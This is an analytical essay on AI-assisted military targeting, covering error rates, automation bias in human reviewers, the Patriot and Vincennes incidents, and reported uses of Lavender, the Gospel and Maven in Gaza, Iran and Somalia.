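Further down the table, the flags become much more reliable even as overall accuracy falls. A test in which half the people are fighters would therefore make the software look far safer to act on than it would be in the city. The flags can also become less reliable during a war, even if the software stays the same. If most of the fighters leave the city and the civilians stay, reliability falls from the level in the second row towards the level in the first.

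This helps explain why some officers accept more algorithmic error at sea. Manson describes an argument that once commercial ships have had time to leave a section of the ocean, forces can treat whatever remains there as hostile. If the civilians have left, the false discovery rate is low even for mediocre software. But a fishing boat that never got the warning is in great danger, because the argument depends on all civilian boats having left.

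In the city, the developers could try to reduce the false flags instead. To bring the false discovery rate down to 10%, they would have to cut the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 1% to about 0.1% while still finding 90% of the fighters. If they require a higher risk score before the software flags anyone, it will flag fewer civilians but usually miss more fighters.

A second check can help a great deal, but its agreement with the first is strong evidence only if the two could have gone wrong separately. Suppose another system examines the 1,890 flagged people with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first system's. It confirms 810 fighters and about ten civilians, so only 1.2% of the people flagged twice are civilians. But if both systems rely on the same misleading phone records, the second may confirm all 990 civilians.

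### One fault repeated across many targets

Errors are correlated when one mistake makes others more likely. If 100 analysts each assess ten buildings and each assessment has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, they will make about 50 mistakes in 1,000 assessments, and rarely fewer than 35 or more than 65. If one tired analyst mistakes a school for a barracks, the others are no more likely to do the same.

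Now suppose one program assesses all 1,000 buildings. Its latest update has a 5% chance of containing a fault that makes every assessment wrong, and without that fault the program makes no mistakes. The average number of errors is still 50, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. Real faults are seldom that extreme. A more likely fault would mislabel every building with a certain kind of roof, or raise the score of every displaced family in a district. Even so, a force could use the program for months without trouble and then make hundreds of similar mistakes in a day.

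A fault can also spread from one step to the next, which the ICRC calls cascading errors. If image software labels a school bus as a troop carrier, a second program may record troop movements on the road, and a third may rank the bus's destination as a target. An officer then sees three pieces of evidence that all come from one wrong label.

Human mistakes are not fully independent either. Analysts go through the same training, and an outdated entry in a shared database can mislead all of them. Engineers who find a software fault can correct it everywhere at once, whereas retraining 100 analysts takes much longer. People involved with Maven told Manson that the system tags every piece of data, which could make it easier to trace a mistake. But the correction comes too late for people hit before investigators find the fault.

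### How a faster system can do more harm

Even with a lower error rate, the number of wrong targets rises if the total number of targets grows faster than the error rate falls. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Neither figure comes with an error rate, so the rates here are hypothetical. At a 5% error rate, 1,000 targets would include 50 wrong ones. If the newer system got only 2% wrong, 5,000 targets would include 100 wrong ones, twice as many as before. The error rate would have to fall to 1% to keep the number at 50.

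These figures are for targets processed, not bombs dropped. Reviewers may reject some of the wrong targets, but they also have less time to review each one. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said that in one exercise Maven cut a targeting cell's time between detection and attack from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025).

Whether speed increases total harm depends largely on what the force would otherwise have done. If it was going to attack the same 1,000 targets over a week instead of a day, better identification saves lives. A quick campaign might also end a war sooner. But if commanders used to stop when they ran out of vetted targets, a system that never runs out removes an unintended safeguard. Kraus suggests that efficient targeting could lead to more strikes, including where civilians are at risk, and considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear.

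### People misidentify targets too

Even in the old tank figures, soldiers got 16% wrong. Before Maven, Manson says, five people might watch drone video all day and still miss a lot. During one US raid in Somalia, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven detected him in less than a second in the team's later test on the same video. Software can also search far more images and messages than analysts can. The ICRC accepts that this may help commanders meet their duty to assess the information available to them.

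Some of Maven's supporters claim that AI would have prevented past targeting errors. After a US drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Another, who had seen US forces mistakenly attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken the shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human."

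The evidence does not support that last claim. Software has been worse than people at recognising tanks, and the Air Force's experimental system was wrong three times out of four. The examples of the shepherd and the person in the bushes are persuasive evidence that software can notice people, but in neither case did it have to decide whether the person was a fighter. Faster detection could have prevented the Kabul deaths only if the crew's mistake was failing to see something. If they saw a man and misjudged what he was doing, a box around him on the screen would not have corrected that misjudgment.

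The software may be best used to look for civilians as well as targets, as the shepherd case suggests. If it mistakes a rock for a shepherd, the crew loses a few seconds checking or perhaps the chance to fire, but if it mistakes a shepherd for a fighter, the crew may kill him.

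## Why human reviewers miss machine errors

In the city example, the software wrongly flagged 990 civilians, and human reviewers are supposed to take them off the list. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag, makes that less likely. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's report for NASA on her experiments with automated aids, calls these two mistakes commission errors and omission errors. An analyst makes a commission error by approving a strike on a doctor with a high risk score although his file shows that he works at a hospital. An analyst makes an omission error when software that looks for civilians near a target misses a family and the analyst, seeing no warning, doesn't look for them.

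Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid missed six that needed a response and gave the wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

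On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or map. Their overall accuracy was still higher, at 88.7% compared with 83.7%, because the aid helped so much with routine events.

People can rely too heavily on a machine even when they underestimate its accuracy. The students did so with the aid, though they thought only about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%.

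### Why people go along with the machine

One cause is workload. The students in Skitka's study had to track a moving target constantly, which left less attention for the gauges. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. However, the aid didn't improve their tracking or make the work feel easier, so they don't seem to have made much use of the attention they saved.

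Time pressure also matters. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each plane was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

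People changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the plane was visible, so the effect of time alone is unclear. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a bit more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures measure reliance on advice rather than error, because some of the people who switched were correcting a mistake.

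Loss of skill makes it harder to notice that a machine is wrong. In the nine-country study, people who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched to the AI's answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who had got them all wrong. This shows the value of skill, but not how people lose it. GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that describes such a loss among officers operating the Patriot air-defence system. They had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and the Army judged that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

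Displays can also hide uncertainty. A label such as "enemy tank" doesn't show that the picture was blurred or that the model's training data included no snow. Displays could address this by showing the evidence behind a label, but reviewers may then accept a wrong label because the evidence seems to support it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only eight of 23 if they thought at least one did.

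Those numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the answer, so those who already found it convincing may have read the sources generously. Still, an intelligence summary that miscites a report could mislead an analyst in the same way. Visual explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the effect.

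Reviewers miss machine errors partly because overruling a good system is usually a mistake, and this cause is the hardest to remove. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree 23 times. The software will be right in 19 of those cases and the reviewer in four. A reviewer who always defers to the software makes five mistakes in 100 cases, compared with 20 for one who always keeps their own answer. Deferring is therefore sensible if the reviewer cannot tell the four cases from the 19, but the review then catches none of the software's errors.

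Better software makes machine errors harder for reviewers to catch, because when a reviewer disagrees with the software, the reviewer is even more likely to be wrong. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

### Whether soldiers and specialists do better

The best military experiment so far is encouraging, with some large caveats. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country sample. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials with wrong advice, compared with 18.2%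 for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Across all trials in this comparison, including those with correct advice, the raw rates were 3.9% and 9.0%.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the source had been extensively tested, whereas the description of its testing made little difference to how often the public switched.

Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove military training explains the cadets' better results. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets also got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, barely above chance. The statistical adjustment includes practice scores, but it may not capture everything that makes someone good at the task or willing to take it seriously. The experiment also tested only commission errors, and the cadets weren't under fire.

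The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as a sign of excessive distrust. That figure looks doubtful because the count seems to include trials in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. Five easier rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in 44% of them, would give about 519 trials, and the paper counts 516. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected advice. For the same reason, the 8.3% may understate how often cadets gave way when the AI contradicted them.

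Medical specialists are sometimes good at resisting wrong advice. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software showed pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four studies that didn't find it tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the result.

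So laboratory studies with students and online workers probably exaggerate the problem for motivated experts. But an analyst who reviews targets may be in a worse position to catch errors than a pathologist, who has a tissue sample to examine and can often learn later what the patient had. The analyst may never find out whether a man identified as a target was a fighter, and without that feedback will struggle to learn when the software goes wrong.

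### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three crew members. In a summary of its inquiry, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

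The machine faults included misclassifications and the poor performance of the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft. This system sends a coded query, and a friendly aircraft's equipment should reply. Training exercises had already exposed its failures, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had gathered the support for a proper fix. By the time of the war, the lack of a fix had become an organisational problem.

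The crews did not prevent the two shootdowns, but the public summary doesn't fault any particular operator's decision, and it says there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The crews had little to check the software against because air-defence systems shared information poorly. The Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own battalion headquarters.

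The Army made matters worse by training operators to trust the software and adopting a largely automatic operating procedure. That would make sense during a heavy missile attack, when people might be too slow to respond. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a tiny error rate could produce a friendly-fire incident. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of 11 engagements.

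The same automation helped Patriot engage all nine missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. That seems right when many friendly aircraft are flying, but it could lead to deaths in a large missile attack if operators hesitate to engage real missiles.

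### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both military and civilian aircraft. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The main official account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), in which the US military investigated its own ship without access to the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage.

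The ship's Aegis combat system collected accurate sensor data, but people had to identify the type of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained in the inquiry's papers that Aegis could not do this, although Kahn and colleagues write that it correctly identified the plane as civilian. The equipment also had two design weaknesses. First, an operator querying the plane's identity had to move the search area by hand as the plane flew on. If he left it over the airport, it could pick up another aircraft's signal, which probably explains the military code he received only once. He announced that the plane was an F-14 fighter. Second, the large screen in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time.

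The crew made errors that the sensors did not. One sailor repeatedly reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, although the display at his station would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without looking at his own display, which would also have shown the climb. A medical team suggested that the sailor had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that his mind had rejected information that didn't fit the attack he expected. The captain was watching the gunboats and had less than a minute for his final decision.

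The captain's crew assignments also removed a check. He had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer to coordinate the air picture. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, called this a sound tactical decision and said the captain could not reasonably have foreseen its effect.

Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the plane was approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its actual height. He held Iran mainly responsible for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn, and nobody faced disciplinary action.

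The F-14 label began with a misleading electronic signal, but the crew then believed one another over a machine that was displaying correct information, so this wasn't a simple case of automation bias. The adviser later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Correct, independent information was on the console directly in front of him, but he didn't look at it.

### How long it takes to review 1,890 flags

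A commander who wants people to check all 1,890 flags in the city needs 31.5 hours of reviewers' time at one minute per flag, or 945 hours at thirty minutes per flag. Ten reviewers could finish the shorter review in just over three hours, but the longer one would take them almost 12 eight-hour days, and by then many of the people on the list would have moved.

The number of civilians who stay on the list depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong flags that reviewers reject. The table assumes that reviewers approve all 900 fighters.

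| Wrong flags caught | Civilians still on the list | Civilians as a share of the list |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 990 | 52% |
| 50% | 495 | 35% |
| 80% | 198 | 18% |
| 90% | 99 | 10% |
| 95% | about 50 | 5% |
| 99% | about 10 | 1% |

Reviewers who catch 90% of the wrong flags still leave 99 civilians on the list. The students in Skitka's experiment resisted only about 35% of the wrong instructions. At that rate, nearly 650 civilians would remain. The 35% comes from a joystick task, so it isn't a direct estimate for targeting, but it shows how far a review can fall short of 90%. Reviewers would also remove some real fighters from the list, and they would remove more if they became suspicious of every flag.

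There seems to be no public evidence on how many more errors reviewers catch when they have thirty minutes instead of one. The improvement depends on what evidence they can check. With half an hour, an analyst might find a hospital staff list and realise that a man flagged for phoning fighters is their doctor. If the only evidence is the phone records that misled the software, the extra time may do little more than make the analyst more confident. Reviewers also check only the people the software flagged, so more time can't help them find fighters it missed.

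### Whether oversight rules give false comfort

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can make matters worse. He writes about government algorithms in general, not weapons. He says most of the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors. He also argues that rules relying on people to do so give officials a false sense of security about adopting flawed systems, and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm. In the city, for example, the software's maker could say that its product only makes suggestions, and the commander could say that an analyst approved every name, which would leave the blame with an analyst who had a minute for each.

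Several simple remedies for these errors have shown no significant effect in experiments. Skitka tested 144 students on a flight task, some alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the automated aid. Even telling students that they had to verify each instruction had no significant effect. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports an experiment with pilots in airline-style cockpits, where making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect either. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told checked more and made fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful pilots feel responsible. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing signals that confirmed the automated aid's instructions, so a reviewer's honest statement that he checked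 may not prove that he did.

Training helped more when it covered automation bias and how to avoid it. Students who received this training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. At those rates, reviewers would approve about 430 of the 990 wrong flags instead of about 630, which is still a poor result. The training did not reduce omission errors, so people apparently learn to question a machine's output more easily than they learn to look for what it has missed.

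There is less evidence on whether changing displays helps. After the Vincennes inquiry, the Pentagon promised to modify the Aegis screens, and Crowe wanted them to separate crucial information and show whether a plane was climbing or descending. These changes address an obvious weakness, but the inquiry did not test whether crews made fewer mistakes with them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs get people to verify the machine's output independently and that some explanations make misplaced trust more likely.

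Reviewers can make a check more independent by recording their own answer before they see the machine's. The physicians in the dermatology study did this, then corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones after seeing the model's advice. But the order may matter less than it seems. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion first or second.

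Green's claim that people can't provide reliable oversight is too broad, because the pathologists mostly resisted wrong advice and a Soviet officer in 1983 correctly distrusted a satellite warning of a missile attack. His point about false security is stronger. The easiest measures to write into a rule, such as a second signature or an order to verify, resemble those that failed in Skitka's experiment. Reviewers need time, skill and a source of information that doesn't share the software's mistakes, all of which are much harder to provide than an extra person in the approval chain.

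## What the record shows in Gaza, Iran and Somalia

Armed forces used AI decision-support systems in Gaza, Iran and Somalia during campaigns that killed civilians. Most public information about the software's role comes from anonymous officials, and the armed forces have released few records to check those officials' accounts against.

### Gaza: Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military used at least two such systems in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender rated people. Most of the detailed claims about these systems come from the journalist Yuval Abraham's articles in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (2023) draws on interviews with seven anonymous current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *Lavender* (2024) draws on interviews with six anonymous intelligence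 officers who had served in the war.

The military has acknowledged the Gospel, describing it on its website in November 2023 as a system that automatically extracts intelligence and gives an analyst a recommendation. The stated aim was for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 in a day. Abraham's sources said that a person looked over each target but didn't need to spend long on it. They gave no error rate for the Gospel, and nobody else seems to have published one.

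Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters. They said the military let officers adopt its lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. If the resulting false discovery rate of about 10% held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The sources said Lavender wrongly flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, people who shared a fighter's name and people using a phone that a fighter had once owned. One source said the developers had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives" in the training data. If so, some of the mistakes came from how people labelled the examples, and a sample check that used the same loose definition would have missed them.

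One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male police officer, however long the reviewer looked.

Abraham's sources also described unusually high limits on civilian deaths. In the first weeks, they said, the limit was 15 or 20 for each junior fighter and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. The military often struck people at home, using a tracking system called Where's Daddy? to learn when they had arrived. To estimate how many others were inside, the military reportedly took the pre-war number of residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. A house that normally held ten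 people would be counted as holding five if half the neighbourhood was thought to have left, even if 20 relatives were sheltering there.

The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders assess proportionality for each strike. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

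The denial is hard to reconcile with a talk at Tel Aviv University in early 2023, reported by the Jerusalem Post, where a colonel in the intelligence unit that runs such systems described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members who resembled known ones. He also said that people made the decisions. The talk therefore supports the claim that such software existed, but not the claim that reviewers spent 20 seconds on each name.

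Later reporting provides the strongest evidence for the casualty thresholds. In *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), the New York Times drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars the limit was often zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules but said its methods remained lawful.

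In 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, which would mean that roughly 83% of the dead were civilians. The military called the figures incorrect. The calculation counts every dead fighter missing from the list as a civilian, so it probably overstates the civilian share somewhat. It also covers the whole campaign and doesn't distinguish deaths that followed a wrong flag from deaths that officers expected and accepted. No public investigation appears to have matched a named victim to a Lavender score or repeated the sample check.

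### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bloomberg produced the two fullest accounts, which the Los Angeles Times published as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (June 2026) and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026). Both rely mainly on unnamed people, but the second article's sources include officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

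The building's history is well documented because anyone can buy satellite images of it. It was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The wall separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website.

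The US targeting database still classified the site as a Guard facility. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter changes by hand. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, described its deficiencies as long-standing. MIDB's more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Los Angeles Times, citing a non-public doctrine document, reported that MIDB also holds the national no-strike lists. A single outdated entry could therefore make the school a possible target and keep it off the no-strike list.

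In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, and nobody passed the note on to military commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years without correcting the entry. The New York Times reported that the analyst also told one other person that the building looked like a school, and that targeting officials were using images that were seven years old. The usual limit for images used in collateral damage estimates is 90 days, but it is not known whether anyone used these images for such an estimate.

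Vetting, which is optional under US doctrine, should have given the military another chance to check what the site was, because officials would have reviewed any new images and disagreements about it. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". US Central Command, which ran the operation, did review targets beforehand, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process.

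Staff loaded the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists took staff hours in past conflicts, but people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that much of the work took several minutes with Maven. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise them.

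The Los Angeles Times reports that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials didn't know why. Relying on the absence of a warning from Maven was an omission error. The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists, whose numbers had fallen sharply, never reviewed the site, but intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders handled the target. Confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings. If all of them relied on the same entry, their agreement added very little evidence that the classification was correct.

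A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for data quality or for detecting flawed intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users' understanding of what such tools do often differs from what the contract says.

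Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the base was probably on a target list the US had built over decades, and that human analysts had missed the changes or failed to record them. They said AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because comparing old and new images or searching the internet could have revealed the school.

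That account is convincing about where the error began, but weaker as a defence of how the military used Maven. Albergotti published in March, six months before officials involved in the inquiry described overreliance on the software. The two accounts are compatible, because people created the false record, Maven passed it on, and some users assumed that Maven had checked it.

It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. The Guard's naval forces were high on Central Command's list, so a slower campaign might have hit the same site. But planners with fewer targets to finalise would have had more time to notice the football pitch. Several news outlets have since repeated the claim that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, but they cite the same Bloomberg reporting and don't confirm it independently.

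Reported death tolls for the Minab school range from more than 150 to about 180. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Bloomberg's September report gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Military Times attributes a figure of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials, while a letter to the Pentagon published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports of at least 175. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. The number of children varies much less than the total, perhaps because the counts include different adults.

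The Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the Iran school strike by mid-October 2026. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the investigation, and one person familiar with it told Bloomberg that the report was submitted in April. In October, unnamed sources said that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still under way. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would try to force the report's release.

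By September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump at one point suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. But in March, a US official and another person familiar with the targeting had told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation appeared to show that the US military had carried it out.

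A UN fact-finding mission found in September that the United States had not taken all feasible steps to check whether the school was a military target, and called the failure worse than negligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day were war crimes. The mission's report is not binding. The duty to verify a target applies whether a person or a program proposed it, so proof that the error began with an analyst would not settle whether the attackers had met that duty.

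### Somalia before and after Maven

The US military brought Maven's image-recognition software to Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, compared the two years before with the two years after. The journalist Namir Shabibi published the results in November 2026 in two articles, *Maven's dawn* and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, carried by Airwars and The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures. The deaths-per-strike row below was calculated by dividing those figures.

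| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for the other 19.

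The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven of 64 (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), could be partly due to chance. If the risk per strike had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear roughly one time in four. The data are therefore good evidence that strikes increased but only weak evidence that a typical strike became more dangerous to civilians.

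Policy changed at almost the same time. Earlier in 2017, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one. They also took place during the "before" period, which therefore includes strikes under both the old and new rules.

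Policy appears to have affected the number of strikes in Somalia more than the Maven software did. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* gives 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years (about six a year), 219 in Trump's first four (about 55 a year) and 51 in Joe Biden's four (about 13 a year). Strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden, even though the military kept Maven and used it more widely. If Maven had been the main cause, they should have stayed high. They rose again in Trump's second term, to at least 190 in less than a year and a half.

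Maven may still have contributed. Looser rules let commanders attack more targets, but those targets still had to be found, and one of the programme's aims was to find more of them faster. The early software was also unreliable. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US wars, and Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there. To separate the software's effect from that of the rules, researchers would have to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the military keeps that information classified. The Intercept acknowledges the other factors and says it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The two headlines link Maven to the increase more strongly than that caveat allows.

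The death counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an earlier tally, counts at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that US forces had confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting fair. US forces confirmed five deaths in the same period. The new analysis counts 104 civilian deaths in four years, so it must include weaker reports, newer information or both. New America, a research institute, estimates that strikes in Trump's first term killed between six and 31 civilians, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025).

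New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that counts using broad criteria may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Official counts, in turn, may understate civilian deaths. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document in which US Africa Command judged only two of 14 allegations from 2018 credible. It also reported that the command might be counting all men of military age killed in strikes as combatants.

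Maven's role is clearer in a 2019 strike in Syria. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people then wrongly judged to be a threat, though the attack might never have happened without that detection.

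### Where each error entered

The table takes the disputed accounts from Gaza and Barisha as true, because otherwise there would be no known error to trace.

| Case | Where the error entered | Check that could have caught it | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Training labels and patterns of phone use | Separate evidence of what each person did | Caused wrong flags |
| Minab | A record nobody corrected | The 2019 note, a recent image or a web search | Passed the error on and did not flag it |
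| Somalia | Unknown | Unknown without records of individual strikes | Unknown |
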